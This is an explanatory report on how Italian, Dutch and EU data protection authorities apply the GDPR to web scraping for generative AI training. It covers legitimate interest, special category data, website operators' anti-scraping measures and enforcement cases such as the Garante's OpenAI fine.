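# Italian and Dutch data protection guidance on web scraping for AI training

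## What does EU data protection law ask of those who scrape the web and those who publish on it?

Web scraping is the automated collection and storage of information from web pages. Companies that develop generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) use it to gather much of their training data. Web pages often contain names, photographs and opinions, so these companies almost always collect personal data. In Europe, they must therefore comply with the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs any handling of personal data.

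In May 2024, two of the national authorities that enforce the GDPR published guidance on web scraping. Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante) wrote for website operators, while the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wrote for private organisations and individuals who scrape. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, has since addressed the same problem for the whole EU. All three rely on the same few articles of the regulation.

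### How scraping picks up personal data

A scraping program automatically requests web pages from servers, as a browser does, and stores what they return. In its guidelines for private scrapers, *Richtlijnen scraping door private organisaties en particulieren*, the AP contrasts this with an ordinary web search, since someone who scrapes is building a database for further use. Some scraping programs work from a fixed list of addresses, while a crawler adds new addresses to its list as it finds links. From a handful of starting pages, a crawler can end up searching a large part of the internet, and the person who launched it often cannot know beforehand what it will collect. The AP and the Garante both count crawling as scraping.

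How much an operator knows in advance about what a scraper will collect depends on the instructions they give it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) distinguish targeted scraping, which follows collection criteria, from untargeted scraping, in which the program explores whatever it reaches. The same software can do either. If its operator tells it to take only addresses ending in europa.eu, or only pages in one language, the scraping is targeted, though the criteria may still be very loose.

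Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with or without a name. A forum post under a pseudonym counts if someone could reasonably link it to its writer. "Processing" includes collection, storage and erasure. A developer that downloads a page and strips out the names an hour later has therefore processed them, and the AP states that even immediate deletion does not remove the need for a legal basis.

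Many developers use ready-made datasets instead of scraping the web themselves. The Garante's note for website operators, *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa*, names three common suppliers: Common Crawl, an American non-profit with an open repository of web data; Hugging Face, a French-American platform that hosts datasets; and LAION, a German non-profit. Their datasets also come from scraping. A developer that downloads one gets the personal data in it, and storing that data and training on it count as processing in their own right.

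The GDPR has no general exemption for personal data on the open web. Under Article 14, an organisation that obtains people's data from a source other than those people must tell them, among other things, whether it came from publicly accessible sources. This requirement would make no sense if public data fell outside the law. The AP gives a more practical reason, which is that agreeing to let everyone see a post does not mean agreeing to let them copy it into a database.

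The GDPR does not cover all scraping. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so a hobbyist may scrape for private use and share the result with a few friends, but the AP warns that this does not extend to posting it in a public GitHub repository. The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. In the AP's view, a foreign company that scrapes to train an image generator for users outside the EU is in principle not covered, but it can no longer count on being exempt once it also offers the product to people in the EU.

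### Who answers for the data

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. The controller must comply and be able to prove it. A scraped page usually has at least two controllers, the website operator who published it and the scraper who copied it, and each is responsible for its own processing.

The website operator's duties arise before the scraper's. The Garante points out that a controller may make personal data public only for specific purposes and on at least one of the legal bases in Article 6. It mentions statutory transparency duties, public tenders, journalism and contracts with the people concerned. For example, a municipality might post its councillors' declarations of interests because a statute requires it. The purpose is to let citizens check on their representatives, and the legal basis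 is a legal obligation. Neither is related to training a language model. The Garante considered whether such an operator should therefore try to keep scrapers out.

Publishing personal data also gives the operator a duty that scraping makes harder to fulfil. If someone is entitled to have their data erased, Article 17(2) requires the controller that published the data to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing them, so that links and copies can be deleted too. An operator that does not know who has copied the page can do little to inform them.

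A scraper cannot rely on the operator's legal basis. Article 6(4) sometimes allows further, compatible use of existing data, but the AP holds that this is in principle for a controller that reuses data within its own operations. A scraper normally takes data from other controllers, so in the AP's view it begins a new processing operation and needs its own legal basis.

Who counts as the scraper in law depends on who takes the decisions. The EDPB works through the usual arrangements:

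- A developer hires a firm to scrape on documented instructions. The developer is the controller, and the firm may be only a processor, a party that handles data on someone else's behalf.
- A developer trains on a dataset that another organisation scraped earlier. Each is in principle controller of its own processing, and the original scraper does not answer for the reuse.
- Two organisations settle the purposes and the collection criteria together. They are joint controllers, even if only one of them scrapes.

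In the second arrangement, a developer downloads a public dataset. The developer needs its own legal basis and cannot simply rely on the supplier's.

### The three conditions of legitimate interest

Article 6 offers six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person concerned, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. A private scraper can rarely use the first five. It has no contract with the people on the pages, and no statute requires it to collect their data. Consent is possible in theory, but the scraper would have to identify and ask everyone beforehand, and, as the AP notes, one person's consent does not extend to the relatives and colleagues who appear in the same text. That leaves legitimate interest (Article 6(1)(f)). Public authorities cannot rely on it for their official tasks, and the AP's and EDPB's texts cover only private scraping.

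A controller that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions, all of them:

1. It, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest. The EDPB asks that the interest be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present, not speculative.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. It has to serve the purpose, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less.
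3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not override the interest. This is the balancing test. It takes in the nature of the data, the consequences for those people and what they could reasonably expect, and it gives particular weight to children.

Suppose a shopkeeper who has had money stolen puts a camera over the till. Preventing theft is a legitimate interest. The camera is necessary if a better lock would not prevent the theft, and if it films the till and not the whole street. Customers can expect a camera there, and it does them little harm if the shopkeeper deletes the recordings after a few days. In a changing room, the camera would serve the same interest, but customers' privacy would clearly outweigh it.

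The example is easy because the shopkeeper knows what the camera sees and customers can see the camera. Someone who scrapes millions of pages often doesn't know what they are collecting, and the people whose data is collected often can't see it happening. The authorities have also disagreed about the first condition, in particular whether a purely commercial interest can ever be legitimate.

### Data that need an exception as well as a basis

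For some data a legal basis is not enough. Article 9 forbids the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Anyone who wants to process such special category data needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), in addition to a basis under Article 6. Legitimate interest is not one of the ten, so a scraper that passes the balancing test comfortably can still fall foul of the ban. (Article 10 restricts data on criminal convictions separately.)

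The AP, relying on judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU, treats ordinary data as sensitive if they reveal something sensitive when combined. This applies even if the information is incorrect or the controller did not mean to collect it. On social media, people announce that they are having surgery and follow pages that reveal their religion, and a scraper collects this along with everything else.

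Two of the exceptions matter here. One is explicit consent, which a person must give freely and for specified purposes, and can withdraw at any time. Like ordinary consent, it is difficult to obtain because the scraper would have to find and ask everybody first.

The other exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The person must have published the data themselves and must have intended, by a clear and active step, to reach a broad public. In the AP's examples, someone who discusses their own health on an open blog meets the test, but the exception does not apply if a relative posts the same news. Nor does it apply to a social media profile that is public only because that is the platform's default setting, as the user has done nothing to show that they wanted a wide audience. If the default is private and the user switches it to public, the exception does apply.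 Even when the exception applies, posting a picture of one's face does not make public the biometric template that software could extract from it.

The ban may therefore not apply to a sentence about a woman's illness on her own blog, but still apply to the same sentence on her brother's page. A program that copies both pages cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

### What force the authorities' texts have

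Every EU member state must have at least one independent authority that monitors how the GDPR is applied. In Italy this is the Garante, and in the Netherlands it is the AP. Article 58 lets these authorities investigate, order changes, ban processing, impose fines and issue opinions to the public. Article 57 requires them to make controllers aware of their obligations.

Guidance is part of that advisory work and is not binding by itself. A company that disregards it breaks the law only if the GDPR requires what the authority has said. Ignoring it is still risky, because the authority can fine the company. The Garante leaves each operator to assess for itself whether to adopt the precautions in the Italian guidance, although issuing them alongside a formal decision could make them look mandatory.

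By contrast, a decision against a particular company binds that company, which can challenge it in court. Each authority acts on its own territory, and where processing crosses borders, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead. For a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin, that is the Irish authority. The Italian and Dutch authorities can object to an Irish draft decision, and if the Irish authority does not accept a reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB.

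The EDPB consists of the head of one authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Its guidelines give a common interpretation of the law but are not binding. The 2026 guidelines are also a draft for public consultation, so their wording may change. An opinion under Article 64 carries more weight. If a national authority does not follow one, another authority concerned or the European Commission may refer the matter to the EDPB, which can then settle it with a decision that binds the authorities. The report of the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, carries less weight. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), a notice on a Dutch privacy site, describes the report's contents as preliminary views that do not prejudge any authority's own investigation.

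The judgments of the Court of Justice rank above all of these, because the Court has the final say on what the GDPR means. When the AP wrote its guidelines, a Dutch court had already asked the Court of Justice about the AP's reading of "legitimate interest", and the AP said it would keep that reading until the Court ruled.

The main texts appeared in this order:

- **21 December 2023:** the Garante resolves to open a fact-finding inquiry into web scraping.
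- **1 May 2024:** the AP announces its guidelines, a date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Announced AP Guidelines for scraping by private individuals and private organisations*.
- **20 May 2024:** the Garante adopts its note, which it announces on 30 May.
- **23 May 2024:** date of the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), which the EDPB posts the next day.
- **17 December 2024:** the EDPB adopts the opinion on AI models that the Irish authority had requested, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024).
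- **7 July 2026:** the EDPB adopts its draft Guidelines 03/2026 for public consultation.

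## What does the Italian guidance tell website operators to do?

The Garante's note suggests ways for website operators to hinder scraping for AI training if they decide they do not want it. The note resulted from an inquiry the Garante opened in December 2023. In the official notice, *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»*, the Garante asked what operators were doing, or could do, about companies that collect personal data in bulk to train generative AI. Trade associations, consumer groups, experts and academics had 60 days to reply.

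The Garante adopted the note through formal decision No. 329, *Provvedimento del 20 maggio 2024* (2024), which states that operators should not read the measures as obligations under the GDPR. When deciding whether to adopt them, an operator should consider what it publishes and why, the available technology, and the cost, especially if it is a small business.

An operator should first ask whether AI training is incompatible with its purpose and legal basis for publishing personal data. The Garante says that people normally publish such data for purposes other than building open databases for AI training. There can be exceptions. For example, a university that posts a collection of speeches for language researchers might welcome a developer's crawler.

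The note leaves open whether scraping for AI training is lawful, which the Garante says depends on the competing rights in each case. An operator may therefore block a scraper that had a valid legal basis.

### Four groups of measures

The Garante suggests registration areas, terms of service, traffic monitoring and action against bots, the automated programs that visit websites. It cites an estimate by the security company Imperva that bots generated 49.6% of all internet traffic in 2023. The Garante admits that no measure can stop scraping completely.

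**Registration areas.** An operator can put personal data behind a login, so that a crawler following links gets no further than the registration form. A scraper would have to open an account deliberately to get in, and the operator could close that account. But ordinary visitors must register too, which gives the operator more personal data to protect. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, the operator may ask only for the data it needs. The Garante cites a Finnish decision against an online shop that made customers create an account for a single purchase. An operator that demands a date of birth and a phone number before showing a page could likewise breach the GDPR.

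**Terms of service.** A ban on scraping in the terms of service lets the operator sue for breach of contract, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter some scrapers, but it does not physically block them. The Garante gives the example of YouTube, whose terms forbid automated access except with written permission or by public search engines that follow its robots.txt file. Such a clause is also useful in copyright law. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, links it to the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, from which rights holders can opt out. Adding the clause costs almost nothing, but to enforce it, the operator has to find out who copied the pages and pay for a lawsuit, which a large company like Google, YouTube's owner, can afford more easily than a small organisation.

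**Traffic monitoring.** An operator can watch its server's traffic for unusual patterns, such as thousands of page requests within minutes from one IP address (a number that identifies a connection to the internet). It can then use rate limiting, which caps the number of requests or admits only those from certain IP addresses. This works best against fast bulk copying. A scraper that works slowly or spreads its requests over many addresses is harder to tell from ordinary visitors. A limit that is too strict can also lock out real people, for example when a whole office shares one address.

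**Action against bots.** The Garante lists several techniques here:

- A CAPTCHA is a small test that is meant to be easy for people and impossible for programs. Every human visitor has to pass it as well.
- Operators can regularly change a page's HTML markup, the code that structures it. A scraper built to find a phone number at a certain place in the code then stops working until someone adapts it. This is less of an obstacle to a crawler that stores whole pages.
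- Operators can put short texts, such as email addresses, into images. A bot then needs software that recognises letters in pictures, but visitors can no longer copy the text either.
- Operators can check their server logs and block unwanted user agents, the names by which programs identify themselves. However, a program can give a false name or one that reveals nothing.
- Operators can use robots.txt to tell particular bots to stay away.

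### Why robots.txt offers limited protection

Websites have used robots.txt since 1994, originally to guide search engine crawlers. It is a text file, placed on the site by the operator, that lists crawlers and the pages they may not visit. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips those pages, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

Some AI developers have announced names that operators can list in robots.txt to refuse AI training in particular, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Google's Google-Extended. An operator can exclude Google-Extended without affecting how its site appears in Google's search results, because the search engine uses a different crawler. This makes robots.txt more precise than a login or a CAPTCHA, which also keep search engines out.

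The Garante nevertheless gives three reasons why the file is weak. The first is that the protocol behind it is not, in the Garante's view, a recognised standard, so scrapers obey it only out of an ethical commitment. Others have tried to give the file more weight. For example, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also provided for its use, according to Chambers.

The second reason is that some bots collect data for many purposes, and AI developers later use that data. The best-known example is CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that, during the Garante's investigation of ChatGPT, OpenAI said 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl. An operator that excludes GPTBot but not CCBot may therefore still be supplying OpenAI. If it excludes CCBot too, its pages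 will also be unavailable to everyone else who uses Common Crawl.

Finally, some developers run bots without declaring their purpose or sharing technical details. In 2024, the Garante cited Anthropic's ClaudeBot as an example. An operator that wants to allow search but refuse training cannot do so reliably without knowing what each bot is for.

### A town council and a members' directory

Whether a measure is suitable depends largely on why the data are online. In September 2024, an Italian town council asked the national anti-corruption authority, ANAC, how to apply the Garante's note to the "transparent administration" section of its website. Italian law requires public bodies to publish certain documents in such a section, and some contain personal data.

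ANAC's board considered the question on 30 January 2025. Legislative Decree 33/2013 requires these documents to be in an open format, and people may reuse them as long as they cite the source and keep the content intact. The decree also forbids technical measures that prevent search engines from indexing the section. ANAC concluded that a council may not use such measures even to prevent scraping. It pointed out that the Garante had expressly left these publication duties unchanged in Decision 329.

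For the council, this rules out a login, as well as any CAPTCHA that would keep search engines from the documents. Putting text into images would conflict with the open format. It is less clear whether the council could use a robots.txt entry aimed only at GPTBot. The entry would not affect search engines, but the council would still have to explain how it fits with a law that allows almost unrestricted reuse. ANAC did not rule on that measure. A rate limit high enough for search engines to index the documents seems easier to defend.

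The council has more freedom over what goes into the documents. ANAC reminded it that published personal data must be relevant and not excessive. A notice that has to name the winner of a contract may not need to include the winner's home address. If the address is left out, scrapers can't collect it from the notice, even if they ignore robots.txt.

Suppose a hiking club lists its members' names and phone numbers on its public website so that they can arrange trips together. No law requires the club to publish the directory, and only members need it, so a login is an obvious solution. The club already knows who its members are, so it would have to collect hardly any new data. It can ban scraping in the terms that members accept when they register. It can also set a low rate limit, because members don't need to open 500 entries in a minute to plan a hike. Search engines may no longer find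 the directory, but that is probably an advantage.

### Security duties and the burden on publishers

The hiking club may decide that it does not need a CAPTCHA, but it must still keep its systems secure. The Garante's advice does not cover "malicious" scraping that exploits weaknesses in badly protected systems. Article 32 of the GDPR already obliges controllers to ensure the ongoing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of their systems.

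The Garante illustrates this duty with an Irish decision of November 2022 against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Between May 2018 and September 2019, third parties had scraped the data of about 533 million Facebook users, using Facebook's search function and tools for importing contacts into Messenger and Instagram. The Irish authority found that Meta had not protected the data adequately, because the settings of these tools did not comply with the GDPR. The Garante had separately warned the public that anyone who processed the leaked data would also be breaking the law.

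If someone copies a page that the hiking club published openly, the club's decision to publish it that way may have been reasonable. But if members have hidden their phone numbers and a flaw in the search function still reveals them, the club has a security problem that it must fix.

Even with this distinction, one can object that the note puts the burden on the wrong party. AI developers benefit from the scraping, while a small club has to learn about user agents and pay someone to configure its server. The developers most likely to ignore the law are also the least likely to respect robots.txt, so the club may spend money and achieve little.

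The best reply relies on accountability, the controller's duty to be able to prove that it complies. The club chose to publish its members' data online, and it is the controller for that publication. In Decision 329, the Garante reminds operators that they must respect purpose limitation, data minimisation, and integrity and confidentiality. It is reasonable to ask them to consider what strangers might do with the data they publish. The decision leaves all the scrapers' own duties in place, including the duty to find a legal basis.

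This reply justifies asking the club to think about scraping and take proportionate steps. It does not make the club responsible for everything a developer does with a copied page. The club can reject every measure on the list, but if it has never considered scraping, it will struggle to show that it took its own duties seriously.

### How the Garante treats scrapers

The Garante has also acted directly against scrapers, and its note cites two cases in which it had declared scraping unlawful. One concerned Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web. The Garante fined it €20 million. The other concerned Trovanumeri, an online telephone directory. Neither case was about training generative AI, so they do not resolve the question that the note leaves open.

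The Garante came closer to that question in its case against OpenAI. In March 2023, after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. It suspended the restriction in April on conditions listed in its later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to tell people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that it was training on their data, and give them a way to object. It also had to stop relying on a contract as its legal basis for training on users' data and use either consent or legitimate interest instead, and it chose legitimate interest.

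On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The fine covered several infringements, including OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of the data breach and its lack of age checks. The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis for training by 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT became available. OpenAI submitted an impact assessment, but its first draft dated from February 2023.

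The Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to choose and document a legal basis in time. As Chiara explains, it did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, and passed that question to the Irish authority. The Irish authority had taken the lead because OpenAI by then had an establishment in Ireland.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision because of that move to Ireland. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February. The Garante sent Ireland only the parts of the case that it considered ongoing and argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, but the court rejected this argument.

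The Tribunale di Roma relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The judge reasoned that this applies whether the infringement is complete or ongoing, because otherwise a court would have to examine the infringement before it could know which authority was competent. OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the first was enough to decide the case, so the court never examined the finding on the legal basis for training.

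The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to deal with the alleged infringements. It adds that any national authority can still bring proceedings against a developer without a recognised establishment in the EU. The judgment thus limits what the Garante can do about companies such as OpenAI, but still allows it to act against others.

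In its annual summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), the Garante describes its preventive work against the use of scraped data in AI training as particularly important, without giving details. It also mentions that in early 2025 it restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. According to Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026), the Garante fined Meta €805 million in November 2026 because Facebook's Android app had accessed photos and videos on people's phones without valid consent. The case did not cover whether Meta used these files to train AI, which the company denies doing.

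## Why did the Dutch authority say that private scraping is almost always unlawful?

On 1 May 2024, the AP announced that scraping by private organisations and individuals is almost always illegal. The accompanying guidelines, *Richtlijnen scraping door private organisaties en particulieren*, explain why. They set out a series of legal requirements, and the AP expects most scraping to fail at least one, though it does not object to the technique itself.

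A company in Utrecht might plan to sell a chatbot trained on posts copied from thousands of Dutch web forums.

### From public posts to legitimate interest

The company can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that the posts are public, and the exemption for private use doesn't cover a product for sale. Moving the project outside the EU would not help if the company still offered the chatbot to people in the EU or scraped their posts to personalise advertising. According to the AP, the GDPR applies even if the company doesn't know that these people are in the EU. A foreign company that wants to exclude them has to filter web addresses before scraping, because by the time it filters the data, it has already collected their posts. Even skipping every site that ends in .nl or .eu wouldn't exclude everyone in the EU, since many Europeans post on .com sites.

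If the company stays in Utrecht, it needs a legal basis for the scraping. Legitimate interest is the only option left, because the company cannot call the scraping compatible reuse when the posts come from other controllers, and it cannot realistically ask every poster, and everyone they mention, for consent.

The AP then read that basis narrowly. It considered an interest legitimate only if the law, including unwritten legal principles, recognised and protected it. Preventing fraud and securing computer systems qualified, and a scraper might also invoke the freedom of information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Making money was not enough, and the AP explicitly applied this to developers who want personal data to train generative AI. A protected interest could also be commercial, as when a bank saves money by preventing fraud. But the Utrecht company would fail at this step if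 its only interest were expected sales.

### Why necessity and balancing are hard to meet

Even a company with a protected interest would have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. The AP says little about necessity in general, but it lists features of scraping that make both tests difficult to pass. The more widely a scraper searches, the more it intrudes on people's private lives. It can combine many years of one person's posts from unrelated sites, and scraping again to update the database makes the intrusion worse. So does a function for looking up individuals, because it allows someone to build detailed profiles. The AP also gives heavy weight to location and financial data, even though Article 9 does not cover them.

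The AP also reasons that the less people could expect the scraping, the more weight their interests carry. Someone who writes on an open forum has more reason to expect reuse than someone whose employer put their name on a website. But the forum user has probably never heard of the Utrecht company, and may have written the post before scraping in its present form was widely known. People are also in a weak position because they usually can't see the scraping and so can't object to it. Even those who know about it may find it hard to get a post taken offline.

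The seriousness of the consequences depends on the purpose of the scraping. The AP contrasts measuring how the Dutch public reacts to a new product with screening job applicants by their posts. For AI training, it warns that prejudice and false information on the web can lead to discriminatory or misleading output.

The company can improve its chances with safeguards, but the AP counts only those that go beyond its legal duties. The company could respect robots.txt, delete or anonymise the data as soon as possible, and grant every erasure request, even those the law would let it refuse. The lack of a robots.txt file on a forum does not amount to permission. If the company could not inform the posters individually, a public privacy policy would not count as a safeguard, because the GDPR would then require it to publish the information anyway.

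### One illness in the database

Even if these measures get the company through the balancing test, some of the forum posts will still be about illness, faith or sex, often someone else's. Neither explicit consent nor the exception for data that people have manifestly made public is likely to cover what a user writes about a neighbour's illness. Dutch law also restricts the use of data on criminal convictions. A private company may process them in some cases, including with explicit consent or when the person has manifestly made them public, but a post that names a convicted burglar will rarely meet those conditions.

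These few posts are decisive because the AP applies the stricter rules to everything in a database that contains both ordinary and special category data. The company would then need an exception for every recipe and football comment too. The AP also applies the stricter rules if the scraper cannot rule out that it is processing special category data.

For the rule on mixed data, the AP cites the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which concerned Facebook's collection of data from other websites and apps. The Court's wording was narrower, referring in particular to data that a company collects en bloc and cannot separate at the time of collection. A company that reliably filters out sensitive posts as it collects them might therefore have a defence. That defence would not cover a company that stores everything and checks it later.

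### Scraping that might be lawful

The AP does not expect every project to fail. It thinks these have a better chance:

- An organisation scrapes public news sites to follow developments in its own field.
- A web shop scrapes its own pages, including customer reviews, to communicate with its customers.
- An organisation scrapes public forums on information security to find risks to its own systems.

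Other projects can probably never comply, according to the AP:

- Someone scrapes the internet to build profiles of people and sell them.
- Someone scrapes closed social media accounts or closed forums.
- An insurer scrapes applicants' social media accounts, even public ones, to decide whether to insure them.

The more promising projects scrape a limited set of pages and do not single out individuals. The insurer might scrape even fewer pages, but its decision could have serious consequences for the applicant. Narrow scraping is therefore not automatically lawful, and the AP wants a detailed assessment of each project beforehand. If it finds a high risk that the scraper can't reduce, the scraper must consult the AP before starting.

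The guidelines' conclusion is more cautious than the announcement. The AP writes that only "(very) targeted" scraping by private organisations seems able to be lawful. "Almost always illegal" is a claim about how often scraping breaks the law, which the AP did not measure, and it overlooks cases that may be lawful, such as a web shop copying its own reviews. The difference matters little for the Utrecht company, because copying thousands of forums is hardly very targeted.

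### The tennis association case

The AP's exclusion of purely commercial interests was already controversial when it published the guidelines. The AP had adopted this reading of the GDPR in 2019, and in 2020 the European Commission told it that the reading was too strict on businesses. The reading is also hard to reconcile with recital 47 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which says that direct marketing, a clearly commercial interest, may count as a legitimate interest.

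Dutch courts had also ruled against the AP. It had fined VoetbalTV, a company that streamed amateur football matches, €575,000. A district court annulled the fine in November 2020 and held that the AP could not exclude commercial interests in advance. In 2022 the Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld the annulment. It left the question about commercial interests open because VoetbalTV had other interests too.

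In 2018 the Dutch lawn tennis association, the KNLTB, sold its members' personal data to two sponsors, a sports goods seller and the lottery company Nederlandse Loterij, to use in advertising. The AP fined the association €525,000. The association appealed, and an Amsterdam court asked the Court of Justice what counts as a legitimate interest.

On 4 October 2024, the Court held that a commercial interest can be legitimate (C-621/22). The interest must be lawful, but it does not have to be set out in law. The AP acknowledged the ruling in its 2024 annual report, so this part of its argument no longer holds.

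The association's sale of the data could still be unlawful. The Court required the sale to be strictly necessary, and noted that the association could have asked members first whether they wanted their data passed on. It also told the Amsterdam court to consider what members could reasonably have expected when they gave their data, and pointed to the risk that gambling advertising could contribute to addiction.

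The Utrecht company can now rely on its wish to sell a chatbot as a legitimate interest. Unlike the tennis association, which could have asked its members first, the company can't easily ask forum users, but it still has to explain why it needs so many posts and why it couldn't remove the names. Its balancing test may also be harder to pass, because the tennis players knew the association that had their data. The judgment doesn't change the AP's views on compatible reuse, consent and special category data, because these never depended on its reading of "legitimate interest".

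A change in the law could make the remaining tests easier to pass. According to Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026), the EU member states agreed in October 2026 to support an amendment that would treat AI training as a legitimate interest. They still have to negotiate the amendment with the European Parliament.

### Why the AP did not treat scrapers like search engines

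Special category data are now the hardest part of the AP's argument for a developer to answer, because a good purpose and generous safeguards do not lift the ban in Article 9. Search engines have the same problem, since their crawlers also collect pages about people's health and religion, and they can't check every page beforehand.

The Court of Justice dealt with this in *GC and Others* (C-136/17) on 24 September 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared when someone searched for their names. The links led to a satirical video about a local politician, an article about a former press officer for the Church of Scientology, reports on an investigation into party funding, and reports on a conviction for sexual offences against children. Google refused, and the French data protection authority declined to order the removal.

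The Court held that the ban on processing special category data applies to search engines too, but only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. Because Google had not published the pages itself, it had to check whether an exception applied only when someone asked it to remove a link, not before indexing them. It then had to weigh that person's rights against the public's freedom of information.

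If the same rule applied to AI developers, the Utrecht company could collect the forum posts first and deal with sensitive ones when someone complained. The AP considered this in its 2024 guidelines and noted that search engines and scrapers both collect pages from sites run by others. But search engines do little with the information after indexing except help people find it, whereas a scraper might analyse the data for patterns or use them to assess a loan application. The AP was unsure whether scraping served freedom of information in the same way. It left open the possibility that the Court might eventually accept the initial collection if the scraper could reliably recognise special category data and remove them before doing anything else with the dataset.

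A year later, the AP returned to the comparison in *Moving forward responsibly* (2025), a consultation paper on generative AI, and this time found significant similarities. Search engines and AI developers both collect as much as they can without targeting, and some AI applications, like search engines, help to inform the public. Scraping for AI might even affect people less in one respect, because a developer trains on a snapshot of the web while a search engine keeps crawling it.

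Even so, the AP would not apply the judgment directly. A search engine can remove a link on request, but developers had no technique that guaranteed the removal of particular data from a trained model. General-purpose models also have many uses besides informing the public. Developers therefore still had to check for an exception before scraping. The AP did not rule out, however, that the Court might later extend its reasoning to AI models.

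The point about removal is stronger. A search engine can wait for a complaint because it can then act on it. If the Utrecht company waits until a forum user complains, information about that user's illness may already be in the model, and in 2025 the AP saw retraining as the only remedy. The other objection depends more on the product, since a developer could build a model mainly to answer factual questions. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB proposed its own conditions for relying on the judgment.

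### How the AP's position has developed

In the 2025 paper, the AP still referred developers to its scraping guidelines, but it also had to consider models that already existed. It estimated that the vast majority of generative AI models fell short of the law, mainly because of special category data. Developers had scraped almost everything publicly accessible on the internet, including sensitive data that people had not published themselves. The AP accepted that such data were probably a small part of the total, but this did not make their collection lawful.

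The AP no longer asked whether the law protected a developer's interest, and instead referred to the EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interest. It also accepted that untargeted scraping seemed, for the time being, to be the only way to gather enough data for a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt for their own uses. Combined with the 2024 conclusion that only very targeted scraping can apparently be lawful, this would leave almost no lawful way to build a foundation model. The AP suggested that developers could improve their position with stricter collection criteria, which would help with both necessity and balancing, and by anonymising personal data before training, which would weigh heavily in their favour.

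The AP followed the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 and concluded that using another company's model is not inherently unlawful. If the developer has verifiably anonymised the model, the unlawful scraping does not affect later users. Otherwise, a company that wants to adapt or deploy the model must assess how the developer made it. If the company finds that the training data included special category data, it cannot use the model.

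That last condition is hard to reconcile with the AP's reassurance. The AP thought it plausible that foundation models contained unlawfully collected special category data. A company that investigated properly would therefore often have to reject the model, unless the developer could prove it was anonymous. Few companies could check this themselves, since developers often supply models without their training data.

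The AP was more optimistic in *Verantwoord vooruit* (February 2026), the final version of its vision on generative AI. It thinks generative AI can be developed and used lawfully under the GDPR, but sees challenges and stresses technical measures to reduce the risks. This does not contradict the 2024 guidelines outright, because a developer could build a model lawfully from carefully selected data while indiscriminate scraping remained unlawful. But the AP now starts from how developers can comply, rather than from how rarely scrapers comply, as it did in its 2024 announcement.

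The AP also promised a legal analysis, on which it had already consulted in 2025, and published it as guidance for developers in July 2026. MLex reported the publication on 14 July in *GDPR obligations for gen-AI developers highlighted by Dutch data watchdog* (2026). *Working with generative AI?* (2026), a notice on the Dutch government website Digital Government, describes the guidance as the AP's initial interpretation of how the GDPR applies to collecting, cleaning and storing data and to training models on that data.

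According to GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI*, the guidance also covers legal bases and data that developers don't get directly from the people concerned. Scraped data usually fall into that group. A checklist published alongside the guidance advises organisations to check first whether they can achieve their aim without personal data. None of these accounts mentions that the 2024 guidelines have been withdrawn, or indicates whether the AP still thinks only very targeted scraping can be lawful.

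## How does the European Board's analysis of legitimate interest compare with the two national positions?

The EDPB takes a less strict view of scraping than the AP did in 2024. It accepts that a company can have a legitimate interest in developing commercial AI and may train on a very large dataset, but it expects many precautions. One of these gives legal weight to the robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs that the Garante had suggested to website operators. The EDPB developed this position in three texts between May 2024 and July 2026.

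### The ChatGPT taskforce

The national authorities used the taskforce to coordinate their separate investigations of ChatGPT. The law firm William Fry notes in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that OpenAI had no lead authority at the time.

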